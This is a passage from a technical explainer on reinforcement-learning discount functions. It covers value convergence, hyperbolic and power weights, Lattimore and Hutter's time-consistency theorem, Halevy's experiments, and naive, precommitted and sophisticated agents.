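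$$\big|\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[F(h')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[G(h')]\,\big| \le \gamma\Delta.$$

The same bound holds if each round also picks the best action. Each action's value differs by at most $\gamma\Delta$ between the two sets, so the largest values also differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$. An update is called a contraction if it shrinks all differences by a fixed factor below 1.

Only one bounded set of values can therefore satisfy the recursion. If there were two, an update would leave both unchanged but also shrink the distance between them, so that distance must be 0. Every bounded starting guess also converges to these values, because if the largest initial error is $\Delta_0$, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $\gamma^n\Delta_0$.

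For example, take a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from 0, the guesses are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. Starting from 20, they are 20, 19, 18.1, 17.29 and so on. Both sequences approach 10.

A starting guess of 0 is wrong by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so after $n$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. This is the same as the bound on the tail, because $n$ rounds from 0 add up exactly the first $n$ discounted rewards. Starting at the middle of the possible range, which is 5 for $\gamma = 0.9$, halves the bound and reduces the number of rounds needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 from 44 to 38.

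In practice, we can't see how wrong the guesses still are, but we can bound the error using how much the last round changed them. If no guess changed by more than $c$, the remaining error is at most $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$. If the largest change was 0.01, the error is at most 0.09 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and at most 0.99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. For a patient agent, the guesses can therefore still be far from the true values when they have almost stopped changing.

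The guesses for the value must be bounded. With a reward of 1 at every step, the true value is always 10, but $V_k = 10 + (1/0.9)^k$ also satisfies $V_k = 1 + 0.9V_{k+1}$ at every step. This false solution grows without limit, so requiring bounded guesses rules it out.

### Summable weights are enough

The tail bounds extend to any weights with a finite sum. As before, $D_n = d_n + d_{n+1} + \dots$. The maximum value is $D_0$, and ignoring everything from step $n$ onwards introduces an error of at most $D_n$. Because the sum is finite, $D_n$ falls to 0 as $n$ grows, so some finite planning depth exists for every acceptable error.

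A vanishing tail also guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter's proof starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum over all policies. Because the sets of actions and observations are finite, there are only finitely many ways to act over the first $n$ steps, so some subsequence agrees on longer and longer histories and converges to a limiting policy. Policies that agree on all histories up to step $n$ differ in value by at most the tail, so the values of the subsequence converge to the value of the limiting policy. That value therefore equals the supremum, and the limiting policy is optimal.

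Hutter's lazy agent receives a single reward, which grows the longer it waits to act. The policies "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on converge to "never act". Without discounting, their values rise towards 1, but never acting is worth 0, so the value jumps at the limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values eventually fall towards 0, which matches the value of never acting.

Consider the weights $1/(1+n)^2$, whose step-to-step factor rises from 1/4 towards 1. For every whole number $j$ above 1,

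$$\frac{1}{j} - \frac{1}{j+1} \;<\; \frac{1}{j^2} \;<\; \frac{1}{j-1} - \frac{1}{j}.$$

When we sum these from $j = n+1$, almost all the terms on the left and right cancel, so the tail after $n$ steps lies between $1/(n+1)$ and $1/n$. The table gives the planning depth for three sizes of error.

| Weights | Maximum value | Error 0.1 | Error 0.01 | Error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^n$ | 10 | 44 | 66 | 88 |
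| $0.99^n$ | 100 | 688 | 917 | 1,146 |
| $1/(1+n)^2$ | 1.64 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each further decimal place of accuracy adds a fixed number of steps under constant discounting, but multiplies the number of steps by ten with the weights $1/(1+n)^2$. The value is just as well defined with these weights, but the number of steps needed to compute it accurately soon becomes large.

### Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum

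Plain hyperbolic weights, $1/(1+\kappa n)$, fall to 0 too slowly to have a finite sum. For κ = 1 they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... The third and fourth weights add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four, the next eight, and every later group twice as long as the one before. Other values of κ change the groups' sums, but the total is still infinite.

A reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 0.5 at every step therefore both have infinite value, so an agent that compares totals cannot prefer the first. The agent also chooses badly between other streams. A reward of 1 at each of the first million steps, followed by nothing, has a value of about 14.4. The agent instead prefers a reward of 0.01 at every step after the first million, because that stream has infinite value, even if the discount weights seem to favor near-term rewards at first.

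Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the hyperbola to a power, which gives the weights

$$\frac{1}{(1+\kappa n)^{\beta}} \quad \text{with } \beta > 1.$$

These weights have a finite sum, and for $\beta$ close to 1 they behave similarly to the original weights. But the tail of the sum then shrinks extremely slowly. For $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 1.1$, it is about $10/n^{0.1}$ after $n$ steps, so calculating the value to within 0.1 by looking ahead requires a planning depth of about $10^{20}$ steps, which is impractical.

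*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) derives the same family of weights in continuous time from the earlier case of an agent with a constant but unknown risk of death. If the agent's beliefs about the risk follow a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, its chance of surviving to time $t$ is $1/(1+t/\beta_0)^{\alpha_0}$. The total weight is then the agent's expected lifetime, which is $\beta_0/(\alpha_0-1)$ if $\alpha_0$ is above 1 and infinite otherwise. A plain hyperbola has $\alpha_0 = 1$, so the agent's expected lifetime is infinite even though it is certain to die eventually, because it gives enough probability to very low risks.

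According to the theorem, the value is well defined if the exponent $\alpha_0 > 1$ and rewards are bounded above, and infinite if $\alpha_0 \le 1$ and rewards are bounded below. Both parts need slightly stronger conditions. In the first, rewards must also be bounded below, or the value could be minus infinity. In the second, the lower bound must be positive, since a reward of 0 at every moment is bounded below but has a value of 0. Rewards between 0 and 1 are bounded on both sides, so for them $\alpha_0 > 1$ is always enough to make the value well defined.

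The other kind of repair keeps the weights and restricts the environment. Lattimore and Hutter's Assumption 7 requires that, for every policy, the expected value of everything after date $t$ approaches 0 as $t$ grows, using the weights from a fixed earlier evaluation date. Summable weights satisfy this in every environment. Hyperbolic weights satisfy it only if rewards shrink fast enough. A reward of $1/(1+n)$ at step $n$ is acceptable, because under κ = 1 the weighted rewards are $1/(1+n)^2$, which have a finite sum. A constant reward of 0.5 violates the assumption, as does a reward that shrinks like $1/\ln n$, even though the latter approaches 0.

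Lattimore and Hutter claim that an optimal policy exists under Assumption 7. But the assumption applies to each policy separately, which is too weak when the weights have an infinite sum. The lazy agent with every weight equal to 1 is a counterexample. A policy either acts at some step, after which no reward remains, or never acts and receives nothing. Assumption 7 therefore holds, yet there is no best policy. The proof works if a single bound that shrinks to 0 covers the remaining value of all policies. When the weights are summable, the tail of their sum is such a bound, so the result holds.

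### Horizons that grow with age

So far the planning depth has been the same on every evaluation date, but under fixed-date discounting it can change as the agent ages. On date $k$ the agent's remaining weight is $D_k$, and the share that lies at least $n$ steps ahead is $D_{k+n}/D_k$. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps until this share falls to a half, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* generalises the definition to any share.

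| Weight on date $k$ | Steps until half the weight remains | Steps until a tenth remains |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9^k$ | 7 | 22 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | $k$ | $9k$ |
| $k^{-1.5}$ | about $3k$ | about $99k$ |
| $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ | about $k^2$ | about $k^{10}$ |

Power discounting, which uses weights $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, gives a horizon proportional to the agent's age. The step factor is $(k/(k+1))^{\beta}$. For $\beta = 2$ it is 0.25 on date 1, 0.83 on date 10 and 0.998 on date 1,000. It approaches 1 because each step increases the date by a smaller proportion.

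This removes the uniform rate in the proof of convergence, since no number below 1 is an upper bound on all the step factors. For example, with the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, if we divide values by the remaining weight so that they stay between 0 and 1, the error on date $k$ after $n$ rounds of updating is at most $D_{k+n}/D_k = k/(k+n)$. Ten rounds reduce this bound to 0.09 on date 1, but only to 0.99 on date 1,000. Enough rounds still make the error as small as we like on any one date, but no number of rounds is enough for all dates at once.

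Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) say in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that their method for general discount functions needs a finite horizon because the step factor approaches 1. Their example, plain hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, has two separate problems. The rising step factor breaks the standard contraction proof, but this also happens with the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which still give finite and unique values. The more serious problem is that the hyperbolic discount weights have an infinite sum, which can leave no finite value to converge to.

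The uniform rate can also disappear without the step factor approaching 1. Hutter gives weights that stay constant between one power of two and the next, then drop to a quarter of their previous value. The step factor is 1/4 at every drop, however late, so it does not approach 1. But the constant stretches keep getting longer, so the current step's share of the remaining weight shrinks to 0, and any fixed number of rounds achieves less and less.

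Hutter recommends power discounting, and $1/k^2$ in particular, because it does not require choosing a time scale in advance. A fixed horizon of five steps, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess. A fixed horizon can also stop an agent from learning. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, an optimal agent with any fixed $\gamma$ below 1 can settle permanently on the worse machine. Trying the other one means giving up some expected reward now, and the horizon limits the benefit of finding a better machine. According to Hutter, quadratic weights avoid this because the benefit counts for more as the agent ages.

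The same growth can delay good behaviour. In the simulations of *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, power discounting led an agent to collect distant rewards only after a delay. Schultheis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated investment problem, where the optimal policy spends income at first and invests it later. Both agents use fixed-date weights, so they could have predicted the switch from the start and are not abandoning an earlier plan.

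Growing horizons also make some learning methods harder to use. Kim and Lee's agent learns to predict its total reward over a fixed number of steps, so that number must be large enough for every date. Kim and Lee extend their results beyond constant discounting only to weights that fall fast enough to keep the horizon bounded.

### Discounted and average reward

As an agent's horizon grows, its discounted value covers more of the future and comes to resemble a long-run average. Hutter (2006) determines when the two agree. Let $A_m$ be the average of the first $m$ rewards, and let $W_k$ be the discounted value on date $k$, divided by the remaining weight. The rewards can be any sequence between 0 and 1. The weights must be positive and nonincreasing, with a finite sum.

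The main theorem is that if $A_m$ and $W_k$ both approach a limit as $m$ and $k$ grow, the limits are equal. Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how $D_k/d_k$, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon, grows with age:

- If it grows at least in proportion to $k$, a limit for the average guarantees a limit for the discounted value.
- If it grows at most in proportion to $k$, a limit for the discounted value guarantees a limit for the average.

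Power discounting meets both conditions, so if either limit exists, the other does too. Constant discounting meets only the second. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, their average approaches 1/2, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between 0.526 and 0.474.

Longer runs make the difference larger. Suppose the rewards are 1 once, 0 twice, 1 three times, 0 four times and so on. The average still approaches 1/2, because each run is short compared with all the steps before it. A constant horizon eventually fits inside a single run, so the discounted value swings between almost 0 and almost 1. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon on date $k$ is about $k$ steps, which covers more and more runs as $k$ grows, so the discounted value approaches 1/2.

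The weights $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ meet only the first condition. On the earlier stream with runs that double in length, the average has no limit, but the horizon grows so fast that the discounted value approaches 1/2. Hutter proves that neither condition can be weakened. For any non-increasing weights that violate one of them, the corresponding guarantee fails for some sequence of rewards.

The weights must also never increase, even slightly and slowly. Hutter constructs weights that fall roughly like $1/k^2$ but with a gentle wave whose length grows over time. The step factor of these weights approaches 1, but on the sequence with runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, the discounted value approaches about 0.18 instead of 1/2 because the wave peaks during the runs of 0.

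These theorems compare the discounted value and the average of the same reward stream, and only in the distant future. They do not imply that an agent which maximises discounted value today will also achieve the best average. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards is worth 1, while nothing now and 0.05 at every later step is worth 0.45. The agent therefore chooses the first stream, even though its normalised discounted value and average reward both approach 0, while those of the second both approach 0.05.

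## Testing whether a discount function keeps plans stable

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 100 on day 30 or a reward of 110 on day 31, and it discounts hyperbolically with κ = 0.2 per day. On day 0, the first reward is worth 100/7 = 14.29 and the second is worth 110/7.2 = 15.28, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. On day 30, the first is worth 100 and the second is worth 110/1.2 = 91.67. If the agent can still choose, it now takes the 100, even though it has learned nothing new. Its preference switches on day 25, when both rewards are worth 50.

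Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 study by Leonard Green, Nathanael Fristoe and Joel Myerson as evidence that many people reverse their preferences in this way. An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses its preference. It waits for the 110 on both days if its factor is above 100/110 ≈ 0.909, and on neither day if the factor is below that.

The reversal also disappears if we keep the hyperbolic weights but tie them to fixed dates. Day 30 then has a weight of 1/7 and day 31 a weight of 1/7.2, no matter when the agent evaluates them. On day 30 the rewards are still worth 14.29 and 15.28 (or 100 and 106.94 if we divide by day 30's weight), so the agent waits, as it planned to.

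### A condition for stable plans

A general test comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. They let the agent use a different list of weights on each evaluation date, and they do not assume that the lists are related. As before, $w(k,t)$ is the weight on date $t$ as seen from date $k$. The discounting is time consistent if, in every environment, all the lists agree on which policies are optimal for the steps that remain. The theorem is that this happens exactly when, for every date $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ with

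$$w(k,t) = \alpha_k\,w(0,t) \quad \text{for every } t \ge k.$$

In other words, the ratio between the weights on any two remaining dates must never change.

The theorem assumes finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a remaining value that shrinks to 0 over time. The 2013 version requires a single shrinking bound for all policies, which fixes the weakness in Assumption 7 of the 2011 version.

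One direction of the proof assumes that the list on date $k$ is $\alpha_k$ times the first list. Switching lists then multiplies the value of every policy over the remaining dates by $\alpha_k$, so the same policies still have the highest value.

For the other direction, suppose that the lists for dates 0 and $k$ are not proportional. We can then build an environment in which the agent changes its plan. On date $k$ it makes a single choice, between a reward of $r$ on date $t_1$ and a reward of 1 on date $t_2$, and it receives nothing else. There are two cases:

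- One list gives some date a weight of 0 and the other gives it a positive weight. Let $t_2$ be that date and set $r = 0$. Under the first of these lists both options are worth 0, so both are optimal. Under the other, only the reward of 1 is optimal.
- Both lists are positive on the same dates. Since they are not proportional, there are two dates $t_1$ and $t_2$ for which the ratio of the second weight to the first differs between the lists. Set $r$ halfway between the two ratios. An agent takes the earlier reward if $r$ is above its ratio and the later one if $r$ is below it, so the two lists recommend opposite choices. (If $r$ comes out above 1, we can divide both rewards by it.)

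In the opening example, the ratio of the weight on day 31 to the weight on day 30 is 0.972 from day 0 and 0.833 from day 30. The agent's preference reverses because the ratio of the rewards, 0.909, lies between these values. If the reward on day 31 is 110, any reward between 91.67 and 106.94 on day 30 produces a reversal, but 90 or 108 does not. An agent that fails the test would therefore change its plan in some environment, but it can keep to its plans in many others.

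Now suppose that the weights slide, so that $w(0,t) = d_t$ and $w(1,t) = d_{t-1}$. For $k = 1$ the condition becomes

$$d_{t-1} = \alpha_1 d_t \quad \text{for every } t \ge 1.$$

Each weight is $1/\alpha_1$ times the one before it, so the list is geometric with $\gamma = 1/\alpha_1$. Geometric weights also pass the test at every later date, because $\gamma^{t-k}$ is $\gamma^{-k}$ times $\gamma^t$. Strotz published the continuous-time form of this result in 1955. We obtained the same list by requiring today's value to depend only on today's reward and tomorrow's value.

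Many more discount functions pass the test if weights don't have to depend only on how far away a date is. We can choose any list of weights at the first date and keep each date's weight fixed as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this produces every time-consistent way of discounting, apart from differences in scale.

### Why many papers accept only exponential discounting

The theorem seems to conflict with the common claim that exponential discounting is the only temporally consistent kind. Skalse and Abate (2025) make this claim in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, and cite both Strotz and Lattimore & Hutter for the proof.

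The difference is in the definition of consistency. Skalse and Abate call a discount function consistent if, whenever one stream of rewards is better than another, it stays better when we delay both by the same number of steps. They use a single list of weights and count delays from the present, so each future reward moves to an earlier weight on the list as time passes.

Their example is an agent that can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise on the next date for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 on the date after that. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. On the next date, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent doesn't exercise. If each date kept the weight it had at the start, exercising would be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, and the agent would exercise.

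Stable plans alone do not require exponential discounting. To conclude that rationality requires it, one must also argue that a rational agent's weights should slide, meaning that they depend only on the delay until a reward. Some writers do treat exponential discounting as a requirement of rationality. Callender (2021) calls this the "Standard Model", a picture that many economists, psychologists and philosophers would recognise.

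Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the assumptions involved. Consider three questions:

- A: on day 0, would you take 100 today or 110 tomorrow?
- B: on day 0, would you take 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31?
- C: on day 30, would you take 100 today or 110 tomorrow?

Stationarity means that A and B have the same answer, because the ranking depends only on the amounts and the time between them. Time invariance means that A and C have the same answer, because only the delay from the present matters, not the calendar date. Time consistency means that B and C have the same answer, because they concern the same rewards on the same dates. Halevy defines all three properties for any amounts and dates, and proves that any two imply the third. For these three questions, this follows because each property equates a different pair of answers.

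| Discounting | A | B | C | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, γ = 0.95 | 110 | 110 | 110 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2, sliding | 100 | 110 | 100 | Time invariance |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2, fixed-date | 100 | 110 | 110 | Time consistency |
| γ = 0.95 on day 0, γ = 0.85 on day 30 | 110 | 110 | 100 | Stationarity |

Sliding weights and time invariance are the same property. Skalse and Abate define stationarity, which guarantees stable plans only if the weights also slide.

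The phrase "preference reversal" is ambiguous for the same reason. Moghimi and colleagues describe a hyperbolic agent that prefers $1 now to $1.10 one step later, but prefers $1.10 at step 366 to $1 at step 365. These preferences are answers to A and B on a single date. Their own agent ties its hyperbolic weights to the start of the task, so it can have both preferences and still carry out its plan when step 365 arrives.

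Much of the evidence about people compares choices made at the same time over different delays. Thaler's questions about delayed sums of money, for example, all measured delays from the same present. Such data can show a failure of stationarity, but to infer from them that people abandon plans, we must also assume time invariance, meaning that preferences over the same delays stay the same as the date changes.

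Halevy therefore asked all three questions. First-year students at the University of British Columbia answered them and collected payments in their weekly tutorials, so waiting for money required no extra trip. Each student chose between $100 and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, first with the earlier payment due immediately and then with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later, the students made the second set of choices again. They also answered the same questions at a tenth of the stakes. A coin toss decided whether the original or the later answers counted for the payments in weeks 4 and 5.

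A student in this design might give matching answers just to hedge against the coin toss. In a second experiment, Halevy therefore did not tell students what the later session would contain, and based the payments in weeks 5 and 6 only on their answers in that session. The analysis covered 117 students in the first experiment and 59 in the second.

More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the students who were not time consistent also had stationary preferences. A person's answers to A and B therefore do not reliably predict whether they will stick to a plan. Halevy suggests that some students changed their answers because they had not foreseen how much cash they would need, which would break time invariance. A substantial gap between stationarity and time consistency remained after accounting for this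 and for the risk of not being paid.

The remaining question is whether a rational agent's weights should slide. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. He gives an example in which a person's preferences about drinking wine violate stationarity, even though the person and their later self agree about whether to have wine on day 10. Anyone who wants consistency without stationarity has to give up time invariance. Lattimore and Hutter are willing to give it up because they want to model agents whose foresight changes with age. They note that children plan a few months ahead, while adults also think about retirement. A defender of sliding weights can reply that weights tied to fixed dates require an arbitrary starting point. Constant discounting doesn't require one, but consistency alone is not enough to justify constant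 discounting.

### Five common discount functions

To apply the theorem, we can compare the weights on two dates from two evaluation dates. The table uses dates 4 and 5.

| Discount function | Weight $w(k,t)$ | Ratio of date 5 to date 4, from date 0 | Same ratio, from date 4 | Stable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | $0.9^{t-k}$ | 0.900 | 0.900 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2, sliding | $1/(1+0.2(t-k))$ | 0.900 | 0.833 | No |
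| Constant horizon, H = 5 | 1 if $t-k<5$, else 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Fixed lifetime of 5 steps | 1 if $t<5$, else 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Fixed-date power | $1/(1+t)^2$ | 0.694 | 0.694 | Yes |

A discount function passes only if every ratio between its weights stays the same when the evaluation date moves, so one changed ratio is enough to fail it. The geometric weights pass because moving the date multiplies all of them by the same number. The fixed-lifetime and fixed-date power weights pass because moving the date does not change them.

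On date 0, an agent with a constant horizon and an agent with a fixed lifetime give identical weights to future rewards. Both would choose a reward of 0.1 on date 4 over a reward of 1 on date 5, because date 5 lies beyond their horizons. By date 4, the constant-horizon agent gives both dates full weight and prefers to wait for the larger reward. It has become more patient, whereas a hyperbolic agent becomes less patient as a reward approaches.

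Plan stability does not depend on values being finite. Raising the sliding hyperbola to the power 1.1 makes the sum of its weights finite, but the ratio in the table drops from 0.891 to 0.818, so plans can still change. Tying the plain hyperbola to fixed dates makes plans stable but leaves the sum of its weights infinite.

### Postponing a reward forever

An agent that changes its plans can end up with an outcome it would have rejected on every date. Lattimore and Hutter show this with an agent that faces the same choice as Hutter's lazy agent but has a constant horizon of two steps. The agent can act only once, for a reward of 1/2 on date 0, 2/3 on date 1, 3/4 on date 2, and so on.

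On date 0, acting at once is worth 1/2 and acting on date 1 is worth 2/3, so the agent waits. On date 1, acting at once is worth 2/3 and acting on date 2 is worth 3/4, so it waits again. On every date it intends to act on the next one, so it never acts and never receives anything. Any agent that assumes it will follow its current plan can keep postponing in this way, although one that predicts its later choices can plan around them.

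With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to wait until date 2 for the reward of 3/4, which is worth 0.6075 at date 0. On date 1, acting at once is worth 0.667 and waiting is worth 0.675, so the agent keeps to the plan and collects the 3/4 on date 2.

Unstable discounting does not always cause endless delay. In the same environment, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.2 plans on date 0 to act on date 1, and then does so. It gives the next step a weight of 0.833 and later steps less. No later reward can exceed 1, so once the available reward exceeds 0.833, acting at once is better than any delay. The two-step horizon has no such threshold, because it gives the next step full weight.

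Lattimore and Hutter call endless delay an example of the worst behaviour that inconsistent discounting can cause. They note that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth but rarely seem to have this problem, probably because few strategic games reward this kind of waiting.

### The cost of small inconsistencies

Rounding errors can make a geometric agent's weights slightly inconsistent, so it matters whether a small inconsistency can do great harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as regret, the value of the agent's original plan minus the value of what it actually does, both calculated with its first list of weights.

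To measure how much the weights change from date $k$ to date $k+1$, add up the changes over the dates that remain:

$$\Delta_k = \sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty} \big|\,w(k,t) - w(k+1,t)\,\big|.$$

Choose a small number $\varepsilon$, and let $T$ be a date from which no policy can collect more than $\varepsilon$ in expected value, according to the first list. Then

$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon + \Delta_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_{T-1}.$$

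To see why, let $\pi_k$ be the policy that copies the agent's actual behaviour before date $k$ and follows its date-$k$ plan from then on. The original plan is $\pi_0$. We first bound how much better $\pi_0$ is than $\pi_T$. Replacing the date-0 weights with the date-1 weights changes this difference by at most $\Delta_0$, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the date-1 weights, $\pi_1$ is at least as good as $\pi_0$, so replacing $\pi_0$ with $\pi_1$ cannot reduce the difference. Repeating these two steps up to date $T$ adds the other terms and ends with $\pi_T$ compared with itself, where the difference is zero. Since $\pi_T$ and the agent's actual behaviour are identical before date $T$, their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, by the first list.

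If rounding changes the weights by a total of 0.001 at each step and $T$ is 100, the regret is at most 0.1 plus $\varepsilon$. But we have to put the lists on a common scale first. A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has no regret, yet if its weights restart at 1 on every date, each $\Delta_k$ equals 1 and the bound is useless. Rescaling the later lists does not change the agent's choices, so we can write the weights as $0.9^t$ on every date, which makes all the distances 0.

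The bound also covers an agent that has stable weights $d_t$ but replans at every step to a depth of $N$. Moving from one date to the next brings one new weight into view, so $\Delta_k = d_{k+N}$. The first list ignores everything from date $N$ on, so the regret is at most

$$d_N + d_{N+1} + \dots + d_{2N-1},$$

which is no more than the tail after $N$ steps. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a depth of 44, this is 0.096. If we measure the loss with the full weights instead of the cut-off ones, we have to add one more tail, which brings it to about 0.19. At a depth of 10 the first figure is 2.27, out of a maximum value of 6.51, so replanning to a shallow depth could be costly.

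No general bound of this kind can be much better. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that always gives a weight of 0 to the current reward and a weight of 1 to the next several. It can take a path that pays a steady reward, but the path pays slightly more per step if the agent enters it later. Since missing the current reward doesn't matter to the agent, it keeps postponing until the rewards it first gave weight to are gone. In a twelve-step version, the regret can be 9.9 when the bound is 10.02. Few designers would choose such weights, so this example is weak evidence about the typical loss.

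### Simulated agents that change their plans

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) looked for these effects in simulations on the AIXIjs platform. Their agent has an exact model of its environment, so errors in that model cannot explain a change of plan. At each step, the agent can take an instant reward of 4 or move along a path that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the instant reward returns it to the start of the path.

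Each agent planned by sampling possible futures, so its plans were only approximately optimal. The geometric and hyperbolic agents looked ten steps ahead and used 10,000 samples per decision. The power-discounting agent looked seven steps ahead and needed 100,000 samples. Each run lasted 200 steps. An action counted as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. The test did not use older plans because the distant part of a plan was often unreliable.

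Lamont and colleagues tested geometric discount factors from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and found no inconsistent actions. Agents with a factor of 0.4 or less always took the instant reward and earned 792 in total, while those with 0.6 or more always followed the path and earned 33,000. At 0.5 the agent switched between the two, probably because the sampling could not reliably separate options of similar value. The power-discounting agent, with weights $t^{-1.01}$, also had no inconsistent actions. It earned 15,412 because it took only instant rewards for about the first 100 steps.

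The experiments with hyperbolic discounting used values of κ from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. Only κ = 1.8 produced inconsistent actions, and it did so at all 200 steps. At each step, the agent planned to take the instant reward once more and then start along the path, so it never started and earned only 792. This is another case of endless delay, except that the agent collects a small reward at every step. At the other ten values of κ, the discount function also failed the theorem's test, but the agent kept to its plans in this environment.

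The reported values of κ do not fit the formula in the paper. The simulated agents took the instant reward when κ was low and followed the path when it was above 1.8, although a larger κ should make an agent more short-sighted. With weights $1/(1+\kappa n)$, starting the path at once is worth at least 62.5 at every κ tested, and taking the instant reward for ten steps is worth at most 11.7, so all the agents should have followed the path. The formula predicts endless delay only for much larger κ. At κ = 10, starting at once is worth 1000/51 = 19.6, while taking one instant reward first is worth 4 + 1000/61 = 20.4. The agent faces the same comparison at the next step, so it delays again.

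## Choosing how an agent acts when its later preferences will differ

When an agent's weights fail the test for stable plans, the phrase "the optimal policy" is ambiguous, because the answer depends on the evaluation date. There are three main ways for such an agent to act:

- A precommitted agent finds the policy with the highest value on date 0 and follows it from then on, even when its later preferences disagree.
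- A naive agent looks for the best policy again on every date, takes the first action of that policy, and assumes that its later selves will carry out the rest.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will do and chooses the best action given their choices.

Lattimore and Hutter give a three-step example in which all three behave differently. On date 0 the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, then on date 1 it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and then 3 on date 2. The date-0 self gives the three dates weights of 2, 1 and 2. The date-1 self gives the two remaining dates weights of 3 and 1.

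| Rewards on dates 0, 1 and 2 | Value to the date-0 self | Value to the date-1 self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | (never has a choice) |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The precommitted agent continues twice and gets the outcome worth 9 to its date-0 self. The naive agent also continues on date 0, expecting 9, but on date 1 it takes the 3 and ends up with the outcome worth 5. The sophisticated agent foresees this switch, so it values continuing at 5 and stopping at 8, and takes the 4 on date 0.

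A sophisticated agent would therefore give up to 1 unit of value to bind its date-1 self. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects to get 9, even though it would gain the most from being bound.

Skalse and Abate define the same three kinds of policy and call the precommitted one "resolute". In their gym example, the resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, which is worth 1 at the start. The naive agent buys it and then goes home, which is worth −1. The sophisticated agent never buys it and gets 0. With a constant discount factor, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality.

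Skalse and Abate also prove that all three kinds of policy exist in every episodic environment, one that always ends within a fixed number of steps. Naive and sophisticated policies can depend on the current state alone. A precommitted policy may also have to depend on the date, because the agent can reach the same state at different times, and the date-0 weights can make different actions best at those times.

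### A game between successive selves

To find the sophisticated policy, we can treat the agent's selves as players in a game, each of whom chooses one action. Backward induction starts with the last self, whose best action doesn't depend on any other self's choice. We then find the best action for the self before it, taking the last self's choice as given, and continue back to date 0.

The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Formally, a policy $\pi$ is one if, for every date $k$ and every history $h$ up to that date,

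$$V_k^{\pi}(h) \ge V_k^{\pi'}(h)$$

for every policy $\pi'$ that differs from $\pi$ only in its actions on date $k$. The condition includes histories that the agent never reaches. In the three-step example the sophisticated agent stops on date 0, but it does so because of what its date-1 self would have done.

Backward induction starts from an agent's last self, and an agent that lives forever has none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an agent still has an equilibrium. For each $n$, they set all rewards after date $n$ to 0 and use backward induction to get an equilibrium $\pi_n$ of the shortened game. As in the proof that an optimal policy exists, a subsequence of these policies converges to a limiting policy $\pi$.

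To see that $\pi$ is an equilibrium, suppose the self on some date could gain $\delta > 0$ by changing its action. Choose a later date after which the tail, by that self's weights, is less than $\delta/2$. Then choose a shortened game that ends after this later date and whose equilibrium $\pi_n$ agrees with $\pi$ up to that date. In the shortened game, the same change of action would gain at least $\delta$ minus twice the tail, which is more than 0. This contradicts $\pi_n$ being an equilibrium there.

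The proof works for all weights with a finite sum. For other weights, Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 assumption is again too weak, and the lazy agent with every weight equal to 1 is a counterexample. Each self is willing to act only if no later self will act. But if no later self will act, the next self would rather act than receive nothing. No policy satisfies both conditions, so there is no equilibrium.

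Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, deal with the missing last self differently. They work in continuous time and assume that discounting becomes exponential beyond some long delay, arguing that people "become rational after a large time". They solve the distant part as an ordinary problem and work backwards from it. This requires the agent's later selves to discount exponentially too, because with sliding weights each later self is impatient about its own near future, even if today's self gives distant rewards exponential weights.

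### Several equilibria with different values

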